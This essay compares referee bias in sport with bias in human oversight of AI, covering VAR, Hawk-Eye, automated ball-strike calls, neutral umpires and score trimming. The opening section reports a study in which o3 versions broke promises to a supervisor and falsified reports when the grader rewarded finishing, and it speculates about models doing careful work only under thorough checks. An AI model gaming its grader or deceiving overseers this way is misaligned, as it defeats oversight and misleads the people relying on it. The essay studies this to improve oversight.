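A model can learn a confident tone without any information about who is judging it. It may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

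The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore separated the two motives. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy was then given a programming task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, though it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

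| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards finishing" | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards honesty" |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also grew in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report, and in some tests of harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. In other tests of harmless choices, the increase was small or uncertain.

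These results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. But Højmark and colleagues also found that two other models became more reward-seeking after training that rewarded them for cheating on software tests. Flawed grading can apparently encourage reward-seeking, though by very different amounts. On one measure of coding style, the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

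The grader in these experiments was automated, and Højmark and colleagues did not test whether the same tendency extends to human raters under pressure. If it does, a model might give careful answers where it expects a thorough check and merely plausible answers where it expects a rushed check. Correcting the ratings for one known bias would not remove that tendency.

### Why sport has no real equivalent

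Football teams also exploit what referees miss, for example by wasting time when they are ahead. But a Premier League team plays only 38 league matches a season, under different referees, and much besides refereeing decides the results, so it learns little about which tricks work. A developer can have a model produce thousands of answers a day, score them all with the same reward model, and adjust the model repeatedly, so the model can learn the reward model's weaknesses much faster than a team can learn a referee's.

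This makes the size of a bias harder to interpret in AI than in sport. If referees add 13 seconds too many for a losing home team, that team gets 13 extra seconds. If a timer makes raters three percentage points more likely to choose a confident answer, the trained model's preference for confidence could be much larger than three points, and every user would encounter it. A small effect in an experiment on raters therefore does not show that a time limit is harmless.

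## Did video review and machine line-calling reduce bias in sport?

Several sports now use cameras to check their officials. In football, a second official watches replays and can advise the referee to change a decision. In tennis and baseball, a machine tracks the ball and either rules on calls that players dispute or makes every call. These systems correct many mistakes, but they reduce bias only if the mistakes they correct tend to favour one side.

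### What the video assistant may review

Football's rule-makers approved the video assistant referee (VAR) for general use in 2018. According to *When technology meets judgment*, which examines the English Premier League, the VAR may intervene in four situations: goals and the play leading to them, penalties, direct red cards, and cases where the referee punishes the wrong player. The referee still makes the final decision, and can watch the replay on a monitor beside the pitch if the decision is a matter of judgement.

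The protocol leaves ordinary fouls, added time and nearly all yellow cards to the referee, and much of the evidence for home bias concerns these decisions. *Effects of the Video Assistant Referee on Games in the Bundesliga* (2024) cites an estimate that a referee makes about 137 perceptible decisions per match. The VAR changes very few of them. *Implementation of the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) as a Career Change-Event* reports that 804 matches from the early trials had about one clear and obvious error every three matches, and that 68.8% of the matches had no review.

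Review might still affect other decisions if referees who feel watched become more careful in general, but the evidence is mixed. Morabito and Scoppa found almost the same home advantage in added time with VAR as without it, but Rogerson, Knight and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the effects of VAR on goals scored and home advantage*, cite an earlier study in which added time became more even. Wühr, Furley and Memmert found that offside decisions in 1,836 German matches favoured the home team, even after allowing for which team dominated play. VAR did not change this, although it can correct an offside decision that leads to a goal.

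### Home advantage before and after VAR

In the best-designed comparison, video assistant referees (VAR) had almost no effect on home advantage in football. Abbate, Cross and Uhrig (2025), in *Video assistant referee and home field advantage*, studied the top leagues of 16 countries from 2009 to 2019. The leagues adopted VAR at different times, so the researchers could compare leagues that had it with leagues that did not yet have it, which helps to separate its effect from changes that affected football everywhere. Referees did give fewer offsides and yellow cards under VAR.

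Rogerson and colleagues compared the last season without VAR and the first full season with it in 20 competitions, a total of 9,076 matches. Before VAR, home teams in the 16 club competitions outscored visitors by about 0.4 goals per match. With VAR, the gap was 0.02 goals smaller, with a margin of error from about 0.10 smaller to about 0.06 larger. VAR could therefore have removed a tenth of home advantage, but probably not half.

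Studies of single countries have produced different results. *Does video assistant referee technology change the magnitude and direction of home advantages…?* covers 1,838 matches in Turkey's top league. Home teams won 59.5% of all points before VAR and 59.8% after it, and visitors still received more yellow cards and conceded more penalties. In *Does the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) mitigate referee bias on professional football?*, Gasparetto and Loktionov (2023) concluded from 2,279 matches in Brazil that referee bias had "diminished, but [was] still present".

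The pandemic may explain this disagreement. The Turkish researchers left out 492 matches played without fans. The Brazilian data cover six seasons of 380 matches each, or 2,280 in total, so Gasparetto and Loktionov must have kept nearly all of theirs. Brazilian clubs played the whole 2020 season and much of the 2021 season in empty stadiums, and VAR was in use in both. Since the gap between home and visiting teams' cards also narrowed in closed-door matches elsewhere, the missing crowds could have caused some or all of the improvement in Brazil.

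A German study has the same problem. According to the Turkish researchers, Dufner, Schütz and Hill (2023) could no longer detect a home advantage in points, goals or yellow cards after VAR arrived. The German study covered 2,448 matches over eight full seasons, four of them with VAR. Germany introduced VAR in 2017, so the last of those four seasons ended in 2021, when most stadiums were still empty.

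Holder, Ehrmann and König (2022) also found that home bias partly decreased with VAR in Germany and Italy. Because some bias remained, they infer that it comes mostly from the advantages of playing in familiar surroundings, not from referees. That conclusion is too strong, because referees still make most decisions without review, and those decisions could account for the remaining bias.

### Why accuracy can rise while home advantage stays

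VAR makes the decisions it covers more accurate. In the early trials, the share of correct decisions in the four reviewable situations rose from 93% to 98.9%. Rogerson and colleagues cite a similar rise, from 92.1% to 98.3%, in 2,195 matches across 13 competitions. In both cases, about four in five mistakes disappeared.

Home advantage can survive this because many of the corrected mistakes had helped the visitors. Suppose VAR corrects one clear mistake every three matches, and each is worth three quarters of a goal, roughly the value of a penalty. If 60% of these mistakes helped the home team and 40% helped the visitors, the home team's average gain per match was:

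(0.60 − 0.40) × 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.05 goals

Correcting all of the mistakes would reduce a home advantage of 0.40 goals to 0.35, a change too small for the meta-analysis to detect. If the mistakes had helped both teams equally, correcting them would improve accuracy just as much but leave home advantage unchanged.

Home advantage also has causes other than refereeing. Abbate and colleagues suggest that fans may mainly affect the players, in which case much of the advantage would remain even with perfect refereeing. Their result therefore shows that the bias VAR can correct is probably a small part of home advantage, but not that referees are unbiased.

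Adding officials who watch the whole match may work better than reviewing a few incidents. Albanese, Baert and Verstraeten (2020), in *Twelve eyes see more than eight*, studied the introduction of additional assistant referees in Europe's two main club competitions around 2010. They found substantial favouritism towards home teams and big clubs before the change and no evidence of it afterwards, while both home and away teams received more yellow cards. Other things may have changed over the same seasons, and some bias may have persisted undetected. Still, the result is encouraging because the additional assistants faced the same crowds as the referee.

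### Reversing 95% of calls at the monitor

When a VAR recommends that a referee look at the monitor, the referee nearly always changes the decision. *Psychology at the screen* (Walker, Staniforth and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,520 Premier League matches over four seasons. VARs sent referees to the monitor 250 times, about once every six matches, and referees reversed their decisions 95% of the time.

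This could mean that VARs choose their cases well. They are supposed to intervene only when a mistake is clear, so most of the decisions they question should be wrong. But the referee at the monitor may also feel pressure to agree, knowing that a colleague with better pictures disagrees and that the crowd is waiting. The judges in the judo experiment moved their scores towards the referee's even in a less stressful situation.

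The reversal rate alone can't show whether VARs are choosing the right decisions to review or referees are simply deferring to them. Suppose one referee judges independently and reaches the right answer at the monitor 95% of the time, while another always accepts the VAR's advice.

| Share of referrals where the original call was wrong | Independent referee reverses | Deferential referee reverses |
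|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 100% |
| 90% | 86% | 100% |
| 80% | 77% | 100% |

The 95% rate could mean that referees judge independently and VARs are almost never mistaken, or that referees nearly always defer, however good the VAR's advice is. Researchers could test this by showing the 250 incidents to other referees without telling them what the VAR recommended. If those referees would have reversed only 80% of the decisions, the original referees probably deferred in many of the remaining cases. Anthropic's figures on how often users approve an agent's commands are hard to interpret for the same reason.

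Walker and colleagues also report that referees stood by their decisions more often when the decisions were about the home team, and suggest that the nearby crowd may be why. If so, moving the monitors away from the fans would be an inexpensive remedy. But referees stood by only about a dozen decisions in four seasons, which is too few to establish a pattern. The researchers also found in their statistical analysis that external factors did not predict what referees decided at the monitor or when the VAR intervened.

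### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

From 2006, players at many professional tennis tournaments could challenge a line call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. A stadium screen showed the crowd where Hawk-Eye had measured the bounce, and that measurement replaced the officials' call if the two differed.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied how Hawk-Eye review affected the officials' own calls. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure mistakes the same way in both periods, including those nobody challenged. They used 109 men's singles matches without review and 589 with it. The table shows mistakes per 100 balls that landed within 100 millimetres of a line.

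| | Without review | With review, first call | With review, after challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, officials called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Ball was in, officials called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| All mistakes | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Final decisions had about a third fewer mistakes under review, mostly because players' challenges corrected some of them. Officials' first calls may also have improved. Their error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points after adjusting for the position and speed of the ball and other features of the match, but this could be chance. There was no sign that officials took less care because they knew a machine might correct them.

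The kind of mistake officials made changed more clearly than the number. Once calls could be reviewed, officials called "in" on 49% of balls within 20 millimetres of the line, up from 43%. Mistaken "in" calls on balls just outside the line rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, while mistaken "out" calls on balls just inside it fell by 4.1 points. On the closest serves, which are much faster than other shots, the overall error rate rose by 7.3 points, from about 32%.

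These estimates include only seven tournaments from the period without review. When Almog and colleagues compared only events that appear in both periods, the shift was about 30% smaller and could be due to chance. Hawk-Eye also has an average error of 3.6 millimetres, so some of the calls closest to the line that were counted as mistakes may have been correct.

Changes within matches support the idea that officials were reacting to review. Officials called more close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and fewer in after it overturned an "in" call. The response to an overturned "out" call was about 9 percentage points larger.

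### How the fear of being overruled moves the threshold

The threshold model can explain such a shift. In the earlier case, the overseer faced social consequences for intervening, whether or not the decision was right, but here the official faces extra consequences only when review exposes a mistake.

Let p be the official's estimate of the probability that the ball was out, and φ the ordinary penalty for a mistake. Let x be the extra expected penalty for a mistaken "in" call, and y the extra expected penalty for a mistaken "out" call. Each is the chance that Hawk-Eye overturns the mistake, multiplied by how unpleasant that would be.

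- Calling the ball out has an expected cost of (1 − p)(φ + y).
- Calling it in has an expected cost of p(φ + x).

Calling "out" is the cheaper choice when:

p > (φ + y) / (2φ + x + y)

Without review, x and y are zero and the threshold is 0.5. If y is larger than x, the threshold rises, and the official calls more doubtful balls in.

*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the tennis research attributed the shift to the psychological burden of being overruled. That explanation works only if some reversals are more embarrassing than others. Challenges exposed 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. If every reversal were as bad for the official as the mistake itself, the probability at which officials call a ball out would fall to about 0.48. They would then call slightly more balls out, which is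 the opposite of what happened.

The threshold would rise above 0.5 only if an overturned "out" call were at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as an overturned "in" call. If it were three times as unpleasant, the threshold would be about 0.55.

The rules of tennis give officials a reason to feel this way. If they let a rally continue and Hawk-Eye shows that the ball was out, the point is over. If they stop a rally and the ball was in, the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Almog and colleagues now favour this explanation, though they cannot separate it from embarrassment, pressure from supervisors or learning from Hawk-Eye's corrections. A senior official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

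### Baseball's challenge system

In baseball, a machine can also correct umpires in public. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB) began letting the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge these calls, and an automated system makes the final ruling. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system upholds the umpire's call.

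Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, or 4.35 per game, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The system overturned 5,686 of the challenged calls, or 54%. Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

The 54% overturn rate overstates how often umpires get close calls wrong, because players challenge the calls they think are mistaken. Lee and colleagues compared umpires' calls with the automated zone for pitches within three inches of its edge, excluding the corners, and found that about 20% were wrong in 2026. Suppose an umpire makes 100 such calls, 20 of them wrong, and players challenge seven of the wrong calls and six of the correct ones. The system will overturn 7 of the 13 challenged calls, or 54%, even though the umpire was right 80% of the time.

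The other 13 mistakes stand and do not appear in the challenge record. If the umpire improved and made only ten mistakes, but players still challenged seven of them and six correct calls, the overturn rate would remain 54%.

Many mistakes go unchallenged. In data up to late August, Lee and colleagues found that players used about 5% of their opportunities to challenge. When the umpire was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged about 19–30% of the time, and the fielding side 31–65%.

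Players may leave a wrong call unchallenged because they can't see the exact position of a pitch or are saving a challenge for later. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a first inning in which Starling Marte didn't challenge a called third strike with two runners on base, although public tracking data put the pitch outside the zone. In another game, Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first pitch with nobody on base. The system therefore corrected the less important mistake and left the more important one.

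Umpires changed their calls in 2026 by moving their threshold for calling a strike rather than by seeing better. On the most common type of fastball, they called strikes on 25% of close pitches outside the zone, down from an average of 42% over the previous eleven seasons. They still called balls on about 15% of close pitches inside the zone. The sharpness of the boundary between their balls and strikes, which measures how well they tell the two apart, stayed on its earlier trend. After an overturned call, umpires seemed to adjust in the direction of the correction, but the adjustment was no longer detectable at the start of their next game.

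Before 2026, umpires tended to call a smaller strike zone for batters who had often made the All-Star team. That advantage also shrank in 2026, though the evidence of a similar change for pitchers is weaker. These results are some of the most direct evidence that machine review can reduce status bias. But MLB changed the official definition of the strike zone in the same season, and every umpire came under review at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the challenges.

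Review shrank the whole strike zone, but its size still depended on the count. Umpires still called the largest zone after three balls and no strikes, when the pitcher is in trouble, and the smallest after two strikes and no balls, when the batter is.

### When the machine makes every call

Full automation removes the umpire's threshold, and a crowd can't influence automated calls during a game. South Korea's top baseball league has used a tracking system for every pitch since 2024. The system sends the call to the umpire through an earpiece, and nobody can challenge it, according to *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026).

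People still decide what the machine should count as a strike. In 2024 the top of the Korean zone was at 56.35% of the batter's height, compared with 53.5% in MLB's 2026 system, a difference of about five centimetres for a batter 180 centimetres tall. Social pressure could influence a league's choice of zone, but the same rule would then apply to every team.

Many people in American baseball prefer to keep a human umpire. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports a 2024 MLB survey in which 47% of fans favoured human umpires with challenges, 30% human umpires alone and 23% full automation. Players and managers also strongly preferred challenges over full automation.

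In tennis, the human official who remains may not be told when electronic line-calling is off. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025, leaving the chair umpire to oversee the match. During a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, an operator mistakenly switched off the system on part of the court for one game, and nobody told the umpire.

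The system missed three balls that landed out. The umpire called two of them himself, according to the All England Club, which runs the tournament. On the third, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit the ball clearly long and the system made no call. The umpire stopped play and, after a phone call, ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game but won the match.

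Kartal is British and was playing in front of a home crowd, but one decision isn't enough to tell whether that influenced the umpire. He also had a simpler reason not to award the point. He believed the machine was working, and when it made no call, the ball was normally in. So what he saw seemed to conflict with a system that is usually more accurate than a person.

He was still paying attention, since he had called the other two balls, but he could not tell whether the machine had registered the ball as in or had not tracked it at all. The club later removed the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking manually. That prevents this mistake, but after any other failure an umpire would need a visible warning that the system had stopped and clear authority to make the call himself.

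## Which changes to pay, panels and publicity reduced bias in sport?

Replays and tracking systems correct individual calls. Sports bodies have also tried to make the officials themselves less biased, for example by paying them more, bringing in colleagues from other countries or publishing their scores. Most of the evidence compares bias before and after a reform. These comparisons need to test whether the change in bias is too large to be chance. As with Butler and Butler's null result, failing to detect bias after a reform doesn't show that it has gone.

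### Salaried referees in England

Premier League referees used to be amateurs who earned as little as a few hundred pounds a match. From the 2001–02 season they received a retainer of £33,000 a year plus £900 a match. Rickman and Witt (2008), in *Favouritism and Financial Incentives*, found that referees had favoured home teams in added time before the change but not afterwards.

An earlier version, *Favouritism and financial incentives* (2005), gives detailed figures. Rickman and Witt compared the 1999–2000 season with 2002–03 and used the First Division, then the second tier of English football, as a control. Its referees stayed amateur, so a general improvement in English refereeing should have appeared there too. The table shows how much more time referees added when the home team was one goal behind than when it was one goal ahead. The figures are one set of Rickman and Witt's estimates,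 from 763 matches, converted to seconds.

| League | 1999–2000 | 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|
| Premier League (referees turned professional) | 31 seconds | 7 seconds |
| First Division (referees stayed amateur) | 6 seconds | 20 seconds |

Home bias fell by 24 seconds in the Premier League and rose by 14 seconds in the First Division, where pay hadn't changed, a relative fall of 38 seconds. If the estimate can move by 14 seconds without a reform, the Premier League's fall is weaker evidence that the reform worked. Depending on the adjustments, chance alone would produce a relative change this large about 6–8% of the time. Some of the professionals also refereed lower-league matches, which makes the comparison less clear.

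It is also unclear which part of the reform mattered. The salary came with fortnightly meetings, training, fitness tests and assessors in the stands. A referee who did badly could lose his place, and one received a 28-day ban in 2004 for wrongly punishing a player. A salary probably influences behaviour more when a referee can lose it, so pay and monitoring may have worked only together.

The league may also have picked less biased referees. Rickman and Witt tried to rule this out by adjusting for differences between referees. Their adjustment accounts for some referees adding more time than others in every match, but not for some favouring home teams more than others. If less biased referees had replaced more biased ones, the estimate would still have shown a fall in bias.

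In the 2008 version, Rickman and Witt also question whether added time is a good measure of favouritism, and acknowledge that other interpretations are possible. An obvious one is that professional referees became better at stopping visitors from wasting time when ahead, which would shrink the gap even if the referees were no less biased.

Professional pay has not eliminated favouritism. Albanese and colleagues cite research on the 2011–12 Premier League which found that referees favoured only two home teams, Manchester City and Manchester United, when awarding penalties. In Spain's 2014–15 season, referees added more time when popular teams were behind and less when they were ahead. The remaining home bias in added time was 7 seconds in the Premier League in 2002–03, and Butler and Butler's figures imply a similar 9 seconds for 2009–2013. The reform may have removed most of this bias, but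 a small amount probably remained.

### More officials and neutral officials

UEFA placed two extra assistants behind the goal lines partly so that the other officials could concentrate on their own tasks. Under the threshold model, better observation should leave fewer doubtful calls for a crowd to influence. Better observation could also explain why both teams received more yellow cards.

Albanese and colleagues measured home bias indirectly, using 2,168 matches from 2007 to 2014. Before matches had extra assistants, home teams received more yellow cards, and visitors fewer, in stadiums where a running track kept the crowd further away. With the extra assistants, the track made no detectable difference. Teams also used to receive more cards when they played opponents from Europe's five biggest leagues, even after adjusting for the strength of both teams, but this pattern weakened after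 the change.

The evidence for these changes is mixed. The track's effect on visitors' cards changed by slightly more than chance would easily explain, but the change for home teams and both changes involving clubs from the big leagues could be chance. The results held up when the researchers allowed for a trend over time, so a gradual decline in bias doesn't seem to explain them. They also held up when the researchers left out the Europa League, which had changed its format in the same season.

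Cricket replaced home umpires with neutral ones instead of adding more officials. In Test matches (international matches lasting up to five days), both umpires used to come from the host country. New rules required one neutral umpire from 1994 and two from 2002. Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton (2014) studied 1,000 Tests played between 1986 and 2012 in *Home bias in officiating*.

Researchers studied leg-before-wicket decisions in cricket, in which an umpire gives a batsman out if the ball hit his leg but would otherwise have hit the wicket. The umpire has to judge where the ball would have gone, which leaves a lot of room for bias. According to The Conversation, visiting batsmen were out this way about 16% more often than home batsmen when both umpires came from the host country, and 10% more often when one was neutral. Using two neutral umpires almost eliminated the difference.

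The 10% figure is about what we would expect if the bias came from the home umpires. The two umpires take turns making these decisions, so if a home umpire's decisions go against visitors 16% more often and a neutral umpire's don't, a mixed pair should average about 8%. Home crowds were present throughout, so Sacheti and colleagues think umpires' favouritism towards their own country is a more likely cause than crowd pressure. *Home bias in officiating* (2015), the published version, adds that home umpires' bias was stronger late in matches. That could reflect loyalty or pressure, since both may matter more when the result is near.

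The Independent reported that the statistician Trevor Ringrose had analysed 20 years of Tests and found that neutral umpires made no difference. He concluded that some countries' players are better at avoiding these dismissals. That could explain why some teams suffer more of them than others, but it doesn't easily explain a gap that shrinks with each additional neutral umpire, unless visiting batsmen happened to improve as the rules changed.

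Home umpires returned in 2020 because of the pandemic, but the old bias did not come back. By then, teams could ask for a replay review, and the earlier bias was well known. Neutral umpires may therefore be one of several ways to reduce the bias.

### Dropping the highest and lowest scores

Changing the judges isn't always practical, so many sports limit how much one judge can affect the result. One method, trimming, drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. Suppose five judges give a performance 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The table shows how the result changes if some of them inflate their scores.

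| What changes | Scores | Ordinary mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 4.80 | 4.67 |
| The judge who gave 6 gives 9 | 4, 4, 5, 5, 9 | 5.40 | 4.67 |
| A judge who gave 4 gives 9 | 4, 5, 5, 6, 9 | 5.80 | 5.33 |
| Every judge adds one point | 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5.80 | 5.67 |

Trimming completely cancels the exaggeration when the most generous judge raises a 6 to a 9. It only partly cancels it when another judge raises a 4 to a 9, because the panel drops the 9 but now counts the 6 it would otherwise have dropped. If every judge adds a point, the trimmed mean also rises by a point, so trimming does not reduce a bias that the whole panel shares.

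Trimming might also change how judges score. A judge who wants to look impartial has a reason to avoid scores that the panel would drop. But a judge who mainly wants to help a compatriot still gains by giving an extreme score, as the third row shows. So we can't tell from theory alone whether trimming makes judges more honest.

*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) is a study of this question in freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform jumps and tricks along a channel of snow. Judges score each run from 0 to 100. The sport used to average the scores of all five judges, but in the 2018/19 season it moved to panels of six, or occasionally seven, and began dropping the highest and lowest scores. The researchers analysed 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs, comparing scores from judges of the skier's own nationality with the other judges' scores for the same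 run.

Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.37 points more than their colleagues did. Afterwards the gap was 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. The gap shrank by about two thirds, but chance alone would produce a shift this large about 15% of the time.

The larger panel explains little of the fall in bias. Even if the added judge always agreed with the skier's compatriot, the measured bias would shrink by only a fifth. The bias fell most clearly in men's finals, from 0.64 points to 0.11. In women's finals it barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47, although these estimates are imprecise.

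The ranking of scores within each panel supports the same conclusion. In a panel of five, an unbiased judge should give a compatriot the highest score 20% of the time, but judges did so 28% of the time. In panels of six, the expected share is 16.7%, and the actual shares were 19% for men and 21% for women. Only the women's figure was clearly higher than expected.

Trimming may not be the only cause of the fall in favouritism. The official results now cross out the dropped scores, so everyone can see which judge differed from the rest. At about the same time, organisers introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores. Snowboard halfpipe could be a useful comparison because it has always used trimming. If favouritism fell there over the same seasons, something other than the new rule was probably responsible.

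The original bias was also small. In an untrimmed panel of five, an extra 0.37 points from one judge raises a skier's result by only 0.07 points. Ski jumping also drops extreme scores, but *Nationalistic bias among international experts* (2022), by the same three researchers, found that the sport's judges still favoured compatriots between 2010 and 2017. The bias was larger among judges from more corrupt countries.

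### Hiding and revealing judges' names

Figure skating has tried both dropping the highest and lowest scores and making judges anonymous. After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union (ISU) stopped showing which judge had given which score. According to BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries*, the ISU wanted to shield judges from pressure by their national federations. The federations choose the judges and may replace those who disappoint them.

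Anonymity also protected judges from critics who might have objected to biased scores. Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, found that skaters' advantage from having a compatriot on the panel rose slightly after the reform. This advantage includes both the compatriot's own favouritism and the effect of any vote trading with other judges. The ISU replaced the whole scoring system around the same time, so anonymity may not have caused the rise, but it clearly didn't eliminate the advantage.

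The ISU began publishing judges' names again in the 2016–17 season, but this did not quickly eliminate favouritism. BuzzFeed News analysed more than 1,600 performances from then until December 2017 and found that judges scored compatriots 3.4 points higher, on average, than the rest of the panel did. This isn't proof of dishonesty, because some judges may have preferred a style of skating common in their own country. The same comparison can't be made for the anonymous years, because those scores had no names attached.

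Publishing scores has limited value if nobody acts on them. The ISU's monitoring system flagged scores far from the panel's average, but it checked each performance separately. A version recreated by BuzzFeed News flagged barely 1% of technical scores. A judge who adds three points for every compatriot could pass every check, though the pattern would be obvious over fifty performances. Sixteen of the 48 judges selected for the 2018 Winter Olympics had favoured compatriots so consistently that chance would produce such a pattern less than once in 100,000.

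The International Skating Union reports that delegates at its 2026 congress heard about data-driven analysis of judging performance. Such analysis could find patterns of bias, but federations that benefit from biased judges would still have a reason to keep choosing them.

### Publicity about racial bias

Publicity may have worked better in the NBA, where the bias concerned race rather than nationality or the home team. In May 2007, the *New York Times* and many other news organisations reported a study by Price and Wolfers, which found that players had more fouls called against them when the referees were of a different race. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, tested whether the bias continued after the publicity.

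They measured how the gap between fouls called on black players and on white players changed with the number of white referees in the three-person crew. A simple comparison of the two groups could have reflected the different roles they tend to play. The table shows how many more fouls per 48 minutes a crew entirely of the other race called on a player than a crew entirely of his own race did.

| Seasons beginning in | Extra fouls per 48 minutes |
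|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.18 |
| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.23 |
| 2007–2010 (after the publicity) | 0.00 |

Players averaged about 4.4 fouls per 48 minutes, so the bias was around 4–5%. It persisted in the 2003–2006 data, which the original study had not used, so it was probably not a fluke and wasn't already fading. It is less certain that the bias later disappeared. A change this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The margin of error for the last period extends to 0.17 in either direction, so a bias nearly as large as the original could have remained.

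Pope and colleagues looked for other explanations. Eleven of the 66 regular referees left or worked much less after 2007, but they had been no more biased than the others. The twelve new referees were no less biased than their colleagues. The share of racially mixed crews fell slightly after 2007. League administrators said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed referees' training or incentives because of it.

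Pope and colleagues conclude that referees most likely changed how they made decisions once they knew about their bias. But because of the publicity, referees also knew that journalists and statisticians might examine their calls. The researchers leave open whether telling referees privately would have worked as well.

Publicity seems to have reduced bias more in basketball than in skating, perhaps because the audiences wanted different things. An NBA referee had little to gain from racial bias and could expect criticism for it. A skating judge who favours compatriots may also face public criticism, but the federation that chooses the judge may be pleased.

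### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they reduced bias, strongest first. The order in the middle is debatable.

| Measure | Bias it was meant to reduce, or may have reduced | Best reason to believe it worked | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral umpires | Favouring one's own country | Bias fell with each neutral umpire added | Another analysis found no effect |
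| Publicity | Racial bias | Bias had persisted for 16 seasons | No comparison league |
| Professional referees | Favouring the home team | Bias did not fall in the league that kept amateurs | Pay, monitoring and selection changed together |
| Extra assistants | Favouring home teams and big clubs | Results held after allowing for a trend | Most of the changes could be chance |
| Trimming | Favouring compatriots | Large fall in men's finals | Overall change could be chance |
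| Anonymous judging | Favouring compatriots and trading votes | None | Favouritism may have increased |

Trimming is low on the list because the evidence that it makes judges more honest is weak. But it necessarily limits how far one extreme score can move the average, so a sport where that is the main concern has good reason to use it.

None of the sports bodies introduced these measures at random, so other explanations are hard to rule out. A federation could test trimming fairly cheaply by using it at a randomly chosen half of its competitions for a few seasons, while keeping the panel size and the types of results it publishes the same at all of them.

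## Which remedies from sport carry over to AI oversight?

Most remedies tried in sport have an obvious counterpart in AI oversight, but researchers have tested few of them on AI overseers. The best direct evidence concerns asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer. We have to judge the rest by results from sport, experiments with other tasks, and whether the remedy acts on the pressure an overseer faces.

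### Scoring before seeing other people's votes

Gymnastics judges no longer see their colleagues' scores while they work. A company could likewise hide vote counts and colleagues' comments from people who rate AI outputs until each has submitted an answer. This would counter audience pressure from other raters. Hiding the models' names as well would counter the status pressure that a famous model might exert, and both changes would be inexpensive.

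None of the experiments described so far tested whether people who rate AI answers resist social pressure better if they write down their own judgment first. The closest evidence is from Deutsch and Gerard's line-judging students. Those who wrote down their own answers first followed the wrong majority much less often.

Hiding raters' votes from each other helps less if their pay depends on agreement, because they can still guess what the others will choose. It also does not reduce the pressure from a timer or from a manager who reads the log.

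### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An AI's recommendation can influence an overseer the same way a colleague's vote can. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that overseers can assess a system effectively only if their judgement is at least partly independent of it. Someone who has read only the AI's summary of a case has little to check the summary against.

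Two experiments support judging before consulting the AI. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, people under time pressure over-relied on the AI less when they did not see its recommendation at the start. In Zhi and colleagues' study, writers who had plenty of time tended to do better without early access to a chatbot.

Other results count against judging first. When time was short, the writers did better if they had the chatbot from the start. Judging first also doesn't stop people from deferring afterwards. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all answered before seeing any advice, yet they usually abandoned a correct answer about someone's income when three AIs contradicted it. People can also stick too stubbornly to a first answer, as Almog's freelancers did when an evaluator could see them switch.

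An overseer's first judgement may be more useful for choosing which cases need a second look than for settling them. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty. Working alone, the overseer objects to 40 of the faulty outputs and 95 of the sound ones, and a second person checks all 135. If the overseer sees the AI's approval first and drops half of the correct objections and half of the mistaken ones, the second person has only about 68 outputs to check, but 30 faulty outputs get through instead of 10.

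Reaching a judgment before seeing the AI's answer is impractical when the AI has written hundreds of lines of code, since the overseer would have to write the program too. But the overseer can still decide what to test before reading the AI's account of its work. The programmers who didn't notice that the billing program ignored refunds might have caught the error if they had first listed what a correct program must handle.

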